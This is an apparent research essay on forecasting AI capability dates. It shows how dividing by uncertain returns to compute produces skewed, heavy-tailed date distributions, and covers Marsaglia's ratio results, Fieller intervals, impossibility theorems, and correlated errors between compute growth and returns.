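In the formula *T* = *n*/(*gk*), an error in *k* changes the waiting time *T* by an amount proportional to the distance *n*. For a target 4 capability doublings away instead of 8, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 1.4 and 3.4 years. For one 16 doublings away, they are 5.7 and 13.6 years. The range is the same in proportion to the waiting time, but its width grows from about 2 years at 4 doublings to 4 years at 8 and 8 years at 16.

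Unlike an error in returns, an error in today's level of capability shifts the date by the same number of months however far away the target is. In Cotra's example, the 95% interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings. At six months per doubling, the 95% range for any date calculated from that horizon is about 1.8 years wide. The error in returns alone gives a 95% range 1.3 years wide if the target is two doublings away and 5.2 years wide if it is eight doublings away. Better measurement of current models is therefore more useful for near targets, while better estimates of returns are more useful for distant ones.

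### Fixed date or fixed capability?

The calculations so far fix a capability and solve for the date, as in the method in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026). A forecaster can also choose a date and estimate how capable AI systems will be by then. Both calculations use the same inputs, but their errors look quite different.

In the running example, capability doubles 4*kt* times in *t* years. This number is proportional to *k*, so its errors are symmetric. After 4 years the expected number of doublings is 8, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 4.7 to 11.3. Starting from one hour, the median time horizon is then 256 hours, with a range of 26 to about 2,500 hours. Each end is a factor of 9.8 from the median, so the range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale but far from symmetric in hours.

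On a chart with time along the bottom and capability, in doublings, up the side, each possible value of *k* is a straight line that starts at today's level, and together the lines form a fan. If the values of *k* are evenly spaced, a vertical cut at a chosen date crosses the lines at even intervals, while a horizontal cut at a chosen capability crosses the steep lines close together and the shallow ones further and further apart. The two cuts give the same probability where they meet. For example, the chance that the target arrives within three years is about 9%, which is also the chance that capability will have passed it three years from now.

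Cotra published a fixed-date forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The forecast is close to symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since the median is 1.6 times the 20th percentile and the 80th percentile is 1.7 times the median.

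The same beliefs can be turned into a forecast of when the horizon reaches 24 hours, if all of the uncertainty is in the growth rate and the forecast covers about a year. Growth from 5 hours to 40 in a year is 3 doublings, and at that rate 24 hours takes 9 months. Growth from 5 to 15 is 1.6 doublings, and at that rate it takes 17 months. The 20th percentile is thus 3 months before the median and the 80th is 5 months after it. (By March Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.)

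For forecasts of a few months, the skew can disappear or reverse. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from a trend fitted to models released up to June 2026. For 1 January 2027, the trend is at 170 and the interval extends further above it than below, from 166 to 176. The trend reaches 165 at the end of August 2026. The top of the interval reaches that score 17 weeks earlier and the bottom about 13 weeks later, so the range of dates extends further on the early side. The interval includes the scatter of individual models around the trend and the uncertainty in their scores, which probably matter more than error in the slope over so short a period.

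That scatter can be large. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, at the top of the interval (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The trend for that day was about 168, and at 14 points a year it would have taken another five months to reach 174. Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in the meantime, but for models better than GPT-4 the change moved scores by only about a point on average.

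### The Rosetta Stone forecast

The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues also includes a longer forecast, of capability at a fixed date. Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, capability would rise by about 1.65 units between October 2025 and October 2028, roughly three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under the study's mapping from capability to time horizon, that gain equals 8.8 horizon doublings, slightly further than the target in the running example. At the ends of the interval for the rate, the gain would be 1.35 or 2.01 units.

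At the central rate, a gain of 1.65 units takes 1.65/0.55, or 3.0 years. It takes 2.5 years at the fast end of the interval and 3.7 at the slow end, so the arrival date ranges from spring 2028 to mid-2029. The late side of the range is longer by about a month and a half. Because the relative error of the rate is only about 10%, the delta method works well, giving 2.4 to 3.6 years, and the mean date is less than two weeks later than the central one.

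Ho and colleagues also convert the fixed-date forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This figure warrants more caution than the forecast in units because the mapping is exponential, so an extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by 45%. The published interval is close to symmetric in weeks, but carrying the error in the rate through the exponential would give about 6 to 64 weeks. The 17-week figure is also hard to reproduce. Adding 1.65 units to GPT-5's score of 2.65 and applying the mapping gives about 1,330 hours, which is 33 working weeks of 40 hours or 8 calendar weeks.

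Such horizons also may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which in the running example would add two and a half years to the date for a target defined by real work. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would delay the target further.

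The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 also assumes one constant rate, which doesn't fit the data very well. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, both outside the interval. Gaining 1.65 units would take 4.7 years at the earlier rate and 2.4 at the later one. Their method also detected a break in 38% of simulations that had none, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports a break too. It finds that the trend for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as for other models on three of four measures, but that several accelerating curves fit each measure about as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

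So far, progress has been faster than the forecast. Based on the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both scales, one of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points. This conversion is approximate because, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, scores can shift slightly as new results come in. The forecast gain of 1.65 units is about 39 points, which would raise the record from GPT-5's 150 to about 189 in October 2028. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a gain of 24 points in the first 13 months. At the paper's original rates, the remaining 15 points would take 1.0 to 1.4 years. That range is about five months wide, compared with more than a year at the start, mostly because fewer points remain.

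The 0.55 units are a gain per year, not per doubling of compute. Like METR's calendar trend, this rate already combines returns with compute growth, so the calculation didn't treat errors in the two separately. That makes it a mild case of dividing by an uncertain rate. A forecaster who needs the returns themselves, perhaps because compute growth is about to change, has to use something like the 22% spread between model families. If the relative error is that large and normally distributed, the 95% range for the same three-year gap is 2.1 to 5.3 years, even if compute growth is known exactly.

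## Why do very late dates become likely when returns are small?

A relative error of 22% in the returns puts the late end of a three-year forecast a couple of years after its median. If the error is about half the size of the returns, the late end is decades away, and with a slightly larger error the forecast range has no upper limit.

"Small" here means small relative to the error. Returns of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.005 put the running example's target 40 years away, but fairly precisely, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 34 to 48 years. Returns of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 are ten times as large, yet their range runs from 2.2 years to 22.5. (Switching from horizon doublings to ECI points multiplies both *k* and its error by five, so it changes none of this.)

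The table extends the running example, with *k* still normal, to larger errors. The median date is 4 years in every row.

| Standard deviation of *k* | Relative error | 5th percentile date, years | 95th percentile date, years | 99th percentile date, years | Chance that *k* is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 25% | 2.8 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2.4 | 11.7 | 58 | 0.6% |
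| 0.25 | 50% | 2.2 | 22.5 | never | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.0 | 306 | never | 4.8% |

The 95th percentile date comes from the 5th percentile of *k*, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the 5th percentile of *k* is 0.5 − 0.329 = 0.171, which puts the date 2/0.171 = 11.7 years away. With a standard deviation of 0.25, *k* falls to 0.089 and the date is 22.5 years away. Raising the standard deviation by a quarter therefore nearly doubles the wait at the 95th percentile, while the early end of the range hardly changes. Once the standard deviation exceeds 61% of the mean, the 5th percentile of *k* is below zero and the 95th percentile date is "never".

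### Zero and negative returns

If *k* is zero, more compute adds no capability, and AI systems never reach the target. If *k* is negative, more compute makes them worse, and the formula gives a meaningless result. For example, returns of −0.05 give 2/−0.05, or −40 years, which would mean that AI systems reached the target 40 years ago, when they are actually moving away from it.

A forecaster who draws values of *k* at random from a normal distribution has to do something about these cases, and the choice matters. With a standard deviation of 0.25:

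- Counting them as "never" puts the 95th percentile at 22.5 years, as in the table.
- Discarding them puts it at 14.9 years.
- Leaving the negative dates in the list puts it at 14.7 years.

Treating the negative dates as ordinary dates is a mistake, because software that sorts them will place −40 before 2 and count the cases in which the target never arrives as the earliest arrivals. Discarding those cases is more defensible, since it amounts to assuming that returns are certainly positive, and all four model families have returns of at least 0.44. But very late dates would remain, because they come from returns just above zero, which this assumption still allows.

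### How slowly the tail falls

The chance of a very late date depends on the *density* of *k* near zero, which is the probability that *k* falls in a narrow band there, divided by the width of the band. Write *f*(0) for the density at zero. For 1/*k* to exceed some large number *t*, *k* has to lie between 0 and 1/*t*. That band has width 1/*t*, so

$$P\!\left(\frac{1}{k} > t\right) \approx \frac{f(0)}{t}.$$

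Doubling *t* only halves the chance. This is a *heavy tail*, one in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

In the running example, the target takes more than *t* years to arrive if *k* is between 0 and 2/*t*, which has a probability of about 2*f*(0)/*t*. With a standard deviation of 0.25, *f*(0) is 0.216, so the chance of an arrival after more than 100 years is about 0.43%. For 200 years it is 0.22%, and for 1,000 years 0.04%. These figures exclude the 2.3% chance that the target never arrives.

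The probabilities of very late dates are low, but they fall too slowly for the date to have a finite mean. A date between 200 and 400 years away is half as likely as one between 100 and 200 years away, but twice as late, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean, about 0.3 years. Each further doubling of the range, starting with 400 to 800 years, adds that amount again, so the sum grows without limit. This happens whenever *f*(0) is above zero, however slightly, and discarding the negative returns doesn't prevent it.

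This problem is easy to miss in a simulation, because the mean of any finite list of dates is finite. But the mean doesn't converge as the number of draws grows. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and the negative draws thrown away, a run with ten times as many draws will typically have a mean about one year later, since it is likely to include values of *k* closer to zero. The median barely changes. If the mean date keeps getting later as draws are added, the cause is probably a heavy tail rather than a bug.

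The tail is lighter if the density shrinks to zero as *k* does. Suppose that near zero the density is roughly *ck^m*, for some constant *c* and a power *m* above −1. Adding up the density between 0 and 1/*t* gives

$$P\!\left(\frac{1}{k} > t\right) \approx \frac{c}{m+1}\,t^{-(m+1)}.$$

The average of (1/*k*)^*p* is finite only if *p* is less than *m* + 1, where *p* is 1 for the mean and 2 for the variance. If the density is flat near zero (*m* = 0), the date has no finite mean or variance. If the density rises linearly from zero (*m* = 1), the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. If it rises as the square of *k* (*m* = 2), both are finite. Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec study conditions of this kind for ratios in general.

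The gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for positive quantities, has *m* = 3 when its relative error is 50%, so the date has a mean and a variance. A lognormal density falls faster near zero than any power of *k*, so every moment of the date is finite. If a forecaster is sure that returns are at least 0.1, the date can't be later than 20 years, so there is no tail of very late dates.

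### Three distributions with the same median

Suppose three forecasters agree that the median of *k* is 0.5, and so that the median date is 4 years away, but they give *k* differently shaped distributions.

A lognormal distribution with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.25 and 1 has a median of 0.5 and a log standard deviation of ln 2/1.645, or 0.421. The 5th percentile gives a date of 8.0 years. The 1st percentile is 0.5 × exp(−2.326 × 0.421), or 0.188, which gives 10.7 years.

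If *k* has a triangular distribution from 0 to 1 with its peak at 0.5, its density is 4*k* up to the peak, so the chance that *k* is below *x* is 2*x*² for *x* up to 0.5. This chance is 5% when *x* is √0.025, or 0.158, which corresponds to a date 12.6 years away. It is 1% when *x* is 0.071, which corresponds to a date 28.3 years away.

With a uniform distribution on 0 to 1, the chance that *k* is below *x* is *x*. The 5th and 1st percentiles of *k* are therefore 0.05 and 0.01, which correspond to 40 and 200 years.

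| Distribution of *k* | 5th percentile date, years | 95th percentile date, years | 99th percentile date, years | Mean date, years | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 4.4 | about 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| Triangular | 2.4 | 12.6 | 28.3 | 5.5 | 0.08% |
| Uniform | 2.1 | 40 | 200 | infinite | 2% |

The three forecasters nearly agree about the early dates but disagree by a factor of almost 19 about the 99th percentile. The uniform distribution's greater width, with a relative error of 58%, explains part of this disagreement, but the late dates depend mainly on how much probability each distribution puts on returns close to zero. Relative error is a poor guide at these percentiles. The lognormal has a slightly larger relative error than the triangle (44% against 41%), yet its late dates come much sooner. The normal distribution with a standard deviation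 of 0.2 has the lowest relative error of the four, at 40%, but its 99th percentile is 58 years, twice the triangle's.

The evidence on returns says very little about that region. The chance that *k* is below 0.1 is 10% under the uniform distribution, 2% under the triangle and less than 0.01% under the lognormal, and four model families with returns between 0.44 and 0.74 can't tell a forecaster which of these is right. Much of the late tail therefore comes from the choice of distribution, which forecasters often make for convenience. (Whether anybody should believe such a tail is a separate matter from how it arises.)

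### Dividing one normal variable by another

So far we have assumed that the distance *n* is known exactly. In practice it is uncertain too, so the date is one uncertain number divided by another. Statisticians have studied the distribution of such ratios, called a *ratio distribution*, since at least 1930, mostly for normal variables.

The extreme case is a ratio of two independent normal variables that both have a mean of zero. If their standard deviations are equal, the ratio *t* has the density

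$$\frac{1}{\pi(1+t^2)},$$

which is the *Cauchy distribution*. It looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, but has no mean or variance. Averaging doesn't help either. As Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains, the average of many independent Cauchy variables has the same Cauchy distribution as a single one. Nobody would forecast from a growth rate centred on zero, but ordinary forecasts inherit part of this behaviour.

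George Marsaglia came across the problem in the early 1960s, in estimates of the life span of red blood cells, which depended on where a fitted line crossed an axis. Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, shows that shifting and rescaling turns any ratio of two jointly normal variables into

$$\frac{a+x}{b+y},$$

where *x* and *y* are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant *b* is the denominator's mean divided by its standard deviation, so it is 1 over the relative error. When the numerator and denominator are independent, *a* is the same thing for the numerator. (David Hinkley objected in 1969 that this form has four parameters where the original ratio has five, and published a correction the next year. Tripling both variables leaves the ratio unchanged, so one of the five was never needed.)

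The density of this ratio is the Cauchy density multiplied by a factor that approaches a constant far from the centre, so the tail always falls like the Cauchy tail and the ratio never has a mean. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) proves the same for any means and variances and for every correlation except a perfect positive one. The density falls as 1/*t*², so the chance of exceeding *t* falls as 1/*t*, as in the derivation from *f*(0).

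Scientists routinely divide measurements without trouble because the tail, although it never disappears, shrinks extremely fast as *b* grows. In the running example, the chance of zero or negative returns is 1 in 44 when *b* is 2 and about 1 in 32,000 when *b* is 4. When *b* is 10, which corresponds to a relative error of 10%, the chance is around 10⁻²³. Marsaglia makes the moments finite by assuming that the denominator never falls more than four standard deviations below its mean. With that restriction, he finds that the ratio is close to normal if *a* is below 2.256 and *b* is above 4. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) relates these "practical moments" to the delta method, the usual rule for propagating measurement errors.

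The condition on *b* is intuitive, since it requires the relative error of the denominator to be below 25%. The condition on *a* is more surprising, because it requires the relative error of the numerator to be above 44%. When this error is large, its symmetric effect on the ratio masks the skew that comes from the denominator.

In the running example, if the distance is 8 doublings with a standard deviation of 4, *a* is 2, and if the returns are 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, *b* is 5. Marsaglia's approximations then give a mean date of 4.2 years and a standard deviation of 2.3. A normal distribution with those values has a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.3 to 8.0 years, compared with a true range of 0.7 to 8.3. If the distance is known exactly, *a* is infinite and the rule doesn't apply, and the dates are clearly skewed even when *b* is 4. Adding uncertainty about the distance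 may therefore make the distribution of dates more symmetric, even though the returns are no better known than before.

When the numerator is known precisely enough that *a* is above about 2.256, the density always has two peaks, one on each side of zero. With the distance fixed and a standard deviation of 0.25 in *k*, one peak is 2.9 years from now and the other is 10.9 years ago. The peak in the past comes from negative returns and holds 2.3% of the probability. The second peak becomes negligible when the denominator is known more precisely. In one of Marsaglia's examples, its height is about 4 × 10⁻⁵³.

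For most forecasts it is enough to assume that the denominator is positive. The date is then before *t* exactly when the distance is less than *t* times the yearly progress, and the difference between those two quantities is normal. In Marsaglia's standard form this gives

$$P(\text{ratio} < t) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{bt-a}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. Hinkley's work also covers this territory. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* describes his result as one for the limit in which the denominator's variance approaches zero. In that limit negative denominators stop mattering.

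### Fieller's interval

The percentiles above describe a forecaster's beliefs about *k*. A *confidence interval* is instead computed from data that give a noisy estimate of the true returns, which are a fixed number. A method for computing 95% intervals produces one that contains the true returns in 95% of repeated samples. Edgar Fieller developed the standard method for ratios in papers between 1932 and 1954.

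Fieller's method avoids dividing the distance to the target by the yearly progress. If *T* is the true number of years to the target, then the distance minus *T* times the yearly progress is zero. The method calculates this difference from the estimates for each candidate *T* and keeps the candidate if the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. (Small samples require a somewhat larger number than 1.96, taken from Student's *t* distribution.) The remaining candidates make up the 95% confidence set, and solving a quadratic equation gives its ends. The method is exact for normal data. Kordas and Petrakos show that it also agrees with the exact ratio distribution, which puts the stated probability between Fieller's limits.

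*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows the same calculation as a picture. On a chart with yearly progress along the bottom and the distance up the side, the two estimates are plotted as a point, and the slope of the line from the origin to that point is the number of years. An ellipse around the point shows the error in the estimates. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have slopes equal to the ends of the interval. If the ellipse is wide enough to touch the vertical axis, where yearly progress is zero, the range between those lines includes a vertical line, whose slope is infinite.

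The interval is therefore finite only if the confidence interval for the denominator excludes zero. At 95% confidence this requires a relative error below 1/1.96, or 51%. In the running example, with the distance known and an estimate of 0.5 for the returns:

- A standard error of 0.2 gives returns between 0.108 and 0.892, and dates between 2.2 and 18.5 years.
- A standard error of 0.25 gives returns between 0.010 and 0.990, and dates between 2.0 and 200 years.
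- A standard error of 0.3 gives returns between −0.088 and 1.088. The set then contains every date later than 1.8 years, with no upper limit.

In the last case, the quadratic also allows dates more than 22.7 years in the past, which correspond to negative returns and therefore mean "never". If the data are also compatible with the distance and the rate of progress both being zero, the set includes every date, because the date depends on the distance divided by the rate, and 0/0 could be anything.

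Researchers tend to find unbounded intervals disconcerting and use other methods, such as the delta method. When the standard error is 0.3, the delta method gives 4 ± 4.7 years, with an upper limit of 8.7 years. This interval is wrong, although it looks much more useful than "any time after 1.8 years". The data can't rule out returns of 0.01, which would put the target 200 years away.

### Why an interval that is always finite can't be trusted

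*The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves that for some problems, no method can always give a finite interval and still be right 95% of the time. In these problems, no interval with a guaranteed confidence level above zero can have a finite expected length. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extends the result and applies it to ratios of regression coefficients, among other things.

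Suppose a method always produces a finite interval for the date, and we run it on data for which the true returns are zero. Nearly all of the intervals will end before some date, perhaps 10,000 years away. If the true returns are instead just large enough to put the target a million years away, the data will look almost exactly the same. The intervals will too, so nearly all of them will miss the true date. As the returns get closer to zero, so does the chance that the interval contains the true date. Assuming that returns aren't exactly zero doesn't help, because they can still be arbitrarily close to it.

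The calculations below illustrate how often the delta method's nominal 95% interval contains the true date when the distance is known and the estimate of *k* is normally distributed.

| True returns, in standard errors above zero | Share of intervals that contain the true date |
|---|---|
| 4 | 93% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 11% |

In nearly all the misses in the top two rows, the estimate of *k* is too high. This makes the projected date too early and the interval too narrow, so the true date falls after the interval's upper limit.

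More data don't remove the problem in principle, because the minimum coverage is zero for a sample of any fixed size (Hwang and Liu, 1992, *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*). The ordinary *bootstrap* recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data and takes percentiles of the results. It doesn't remove the problem either, because its intervals are always finite. Franz describes a version by Hwang that does work, because it resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio. Franz also warns against using Fieller's method but reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite. The unbounded sets count as successes in the confidence level, so the finite intervals alone can contain the true ratio at an arbitrarily low rate.

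Two of the problems that Gleser and Hwang cover also arise in AI forecasting. The first is *inverse regression*, which means fitting a line and finding where it reaches a given height. Forecasters do this when they fit time horizon against release date and calculate the date it will reach the target as (target − intercept)/slope. The second is *errors-in-variables regression*, the problem that causes attenuation when compute figures are noisy.

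The published trends are still useful, because the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible true values. METR's doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to between 2.3 and 3.4 doublings a year, which is far from zero, so Fieller's interval is finite and the delta method is about right. The theorem matters in practice when somebody estimates the returns separately, from a few models, and gets a standard error that is a large fraction of the estimate.

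### The estimate of algorithmic progress

A published estimate by Whitfill and colleagues shows the effect of dividing by uncertain returns at a moderate level of error. It isn't a date, but it comes from the same division. The researchers calculate the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, from the growth of time horizon, *Y*, and training compute, *C*:

$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \frac{1}{k}\,\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} - \frac{d\ln C}{dt}.$$

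The first term on the right is the growth of effective compute. With their slope of 0.454, the result is 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. The upper end of the interval is 2.35 above the estimate, almost four times as far from it as the lower end, which is 0.60 below. As a yearly factor, the estimate is 3.5, with an interval of 1.9 to 37.

To get the interval, the researchers resampled METR's data 10,000 times and paired each resample with a value of *k* from a normal distribution. The paper doesn't give the growth rates or the standard error of *k*, but it is possible to work out roughly what they were. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 12/7 × ln 2, or 1.19 a year in logarithms. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 for effective compute, so training compute must have grown by 2.62 − 1.265, or about 1.35, which is a factor of 3.9 a year. If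 those two growth rates stay put, the upper end of the interval requires

$$k = \frac{1.19}{3.614 + 1.35} \approx 0.24,$$

a little over half the central estimate. The lower end requires 0.59.

These two values aren't equally far from 0.454, as they would be if a normal error in *k* were the only source of uncertainty. The resampled growth rates must account for some of the interval's shape, so the returns behind the upper end may have been somewhat higher than 0.24. Still, the two ends suggest a relative standard error of 15% to 24% for *k*. That is several times the roughly 5% the fit would imply if its 30 points were independent, probably because the researchers used clustered errors, which allow the errors of related points to be correlated. The estimated standard error is also close to the 22% spread between model families.

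Subtracting training compute makes the relative uncertainty even larger. The upper arm of the interval, 2.35, is 90% of the 2.62 for effective compute but 186% of the 1.265 left after the subtraction.

At a relative error of 24%, the interval is skewed, but the heavy tail hardly affects it. A draw of *k* has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being negative, so 10,000 draws probably include none. If the relative error had been 50%, more than 200 of the draws would have been negative. Even if the researchers had correctly treated those as the lowest returns, the 2.5th percentile of *k* would have been 0.009. The upper end of the interval would then have been about 129 instead of 3.6, which would mean that algorithms improve by a factor of 10⁵⁶ a year.

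## What if the errors in returns and in compute growth are linked?

So far the running example has fixed compute growth at four doublings a year, but compute growth is uncertain too. An error in it matters as much as an error of the same proportion in the returns, because the date depends on the product *gk*. If slow compute growth tends to come with poor returns, the two errors compound and the range of dates widens, but if it tends to come with good returns, they partly cancel.

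### The covariance formula

Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction:

$$\ln T = \ln n - \ln g - \ln k.$$

If the distance *n* is known, the variance of the log date is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln T) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln g) + \mathrm{Var}(\ln k) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln g, \ln k).$$

The *covariance* in the last term measures how much two quantities move together. It equals their correlation ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, multiplied by both standard deviations. The minus signs in front of ln *g* and ln *k* cancel, so a positive correlation makes the date less certain.

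If *g* and *k* are lognormal with medians of 4 and 0.5, and the standard deviations of their logarithms are 0.25 and 0.35, the median date is 4 years away whatever the correlation. With no correlation, the variance of the log date is 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.185, so its standard deviation is 0.43. Dividing and multiplying the median by exp(1.645 × 0.43) = 2.03 gives a 90% range of about 2.0 to 8.1 years.

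| Correlation of ln *g* and ln *k* | Log standard deviation of the date | 90% range, years | Mean date, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.28 | 2.5 to 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 2.0 to 8.1 | 4.4 |
| +0.6 | 0.54 | 1.6 to 9.7 | 4.6 |

If *k* were the only uncertain input, the range would be 2.2 to 7.1 years. Adding uncertainty about compute growth, with a correlation of −0.6, makes the range narrower. This happens whenever the correlation ρ is below −σ_g/(2σ_k), where σ_g and σ_k are the log standard deviations of *g* and *k*. Here, that threshold is −0.36.

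The sign of the correlation depends on how the forecaster states compute growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth of the world's AI chips as 3.3 times a year and as a doubling every seven months. A doubling time is 1/*g*, so its logarithm is −ln *g*, and any correlation with it has the opposite sign to the correlation with ln *g*. The covariance term in the formula then needs a minus sign. A forecaster who copies a correlation of +0.6 from a model built on growth rates into one built on doubling times, without changing its sign, will get a range of 2.5 to 6.4 years when it should be 1.6 to 9.7.

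### An error that cancels

One link between *g* and *k* comes purely from the way forecasters estimate them. Many calculate returns as past capability growth divided by past compute growth. If they overstate past compute growth, they understate the returns.

Let *h* be past capability growth in doublings a year, *g*ₚ past compute growth and *g*_f future compute growth, with a hat on anything estimated. Then

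$$\hat k = \frac{h}{\hat g_p},$$

$$\hat T = \frac{n}{\hat g_f\,\hat k} = \frac{n}{h}\cdot\frac{\hat g_p}{\hat g_f},$$

$$\hat g_f = \hat g_p \;\Rightarrow\; \hat T = \frac{n}{h}.$$

If compute stays on its past trend, the forecast date depends only on how fast capability has been growing, so the forecast simply extends the calendar trend. If the estimate of future compute growth comes from another source, such as a forecast of chip production or power supply, nothing offsets the error in the estimate of past growth, and the full error carries over to the date. Whitfill and colleagues use the same relation between compute and capability to turn OpenAI's compute plans into a forecast of time horizons.

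In the running example, capability has been doubling twice a year. Suppose compute has been doubling four times a year, but an analyst believes it has been doubling five times a year. The analyst would then calculate returns of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

| Assumed future compute growth | Date with correct past growth, years | Date with overstated past growth, years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the past | 4 | 4 |
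| Half of past growth | 8 | 8 |
| 4 doublings a year, from a chip forecast | 4 | 5 |
| 2 doublings a year, from a power forecast | 8 | 10 |

The error cancels even when compute growth slows, as long as the analyst states the slowdown as a fraction of past growth. The forecast then depends on the ratio of future to past growth.

For the same reason, both growth rates have to use the same measure of compute. Training compute has been growing by 2.32 doublings a year and the stock of AI chips by 1.72. An analyst who divides by the growth of training compute to get the returns, and then multiplies by the growth of the chip stock to get a date, will put the target 5.4 years away instead of 4. The extra 1.4 years look like a slowdown but come entirely from switching measures.

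In the covariance formula, an independent error in past growth makes the correlation between ln *g* and ln *k* equal to minus the ratio of the log standard deviation of *g* to that of *k*. With log standard deviations of 0.25 for *g* and 0.35 for *k*, the correlation is −0.71 and the range of dates is 2.7 to 6.0 years. If future growth is instead a separate estimate with its own log standard deviation of 0.25, the range goes back to 2.0 to 8.1 years.

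### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

The errors are usually still linked when the slope comes from a model family, as the slope of 0.454 does. That slope doesn't depend on an estimate of past compute growth, but the growth of effective compute depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, which analysts usually calculate as the improvement that training compute doesn't explain. If the slope is too low, they attribute too little of the improvement to training compute and too much to algorithmic progress. The product *gk* still equals past capability growth, so the errors still cancel in forecasts that continue the trend.

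Something similar happens when analysts estimate returns and algorithmic progress together from many developers' models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this with hundreds of models and warns of the same difficulty in separating the two that Ho and colleagues had. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects more specifically that developers choose how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with the best algorithms also use the most training data, a regression attributes gains from the algorithms to the data, so it overstates the returns to data and understates algorithmic progress. If developers with good algorithms feel less need to scale, both errors are reversed.

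Whitfill measured the effect on simulated data, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size, the estimate was 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. These figures depend heavily on how much Whitfill assumed algorithms differ between developers. Some real evidence supports a negative correlation, since the returns to data in the 2024 study are only about a ninth of those from experiments that kept algorithms fixed, although the two could differ for other reasons.

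The note's equations imply that the two errors offset exactly in the total rate of progress, though the note doesn't discuss forecasts. A forecaster who takes both the returns and the rate of algorithmic progress from the same regression, and assumes that scaling stays on trend, will therefore get the right date even if both numbers are badly wrong. If the rate of algorithmic progress comes from another study instead, the errors may not offset, and the date could be wrong.

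### Does faster scaling lower the returns?

Other links would exist even with perfect data. For example, the errors would be negatively correlated if scaling compute faster itself lowered the returns. The curved fit of Whitfill and colleagues shows returns falling as the amount of compute rises. If returns depend only on that amount, their fall delays the date of reaching the target but doesn't link the errors, because the target takes the same number of compute doublings at any speed.

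The errors could be linked if algorithms improve with time rather than with compute. In the running example, the measured returns to training compute are 0.86, because algorithms contribute 1.68 doublings a year and hardware contributes 2.32. If training compute sped up to 3.32 doublings a year and algorithmic progress stayed the same, capability would double 2.5 times a year and the measured returns would fall to 0.75. If algorithmic progress rose in proportion to compute, the returns would stay at 0.86 and the errors would not be linked.

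The evidence for a link is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that steady algorithmic progress may mostly reflect steady growth in compute. In its experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older kind of network to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so developers gained more from the same invention as they scaled up. But these models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that applying the results to modern training runs means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if algorithms advance only with scale, and better data seems a likelier cause.

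### Experiments and researchers

Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because developers need compute for experiments. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2, or by a factor of 3.5 if AI systems did all the research, since they also need compute to run. The commenter bases these figures on a simple production function rather than on measurements.

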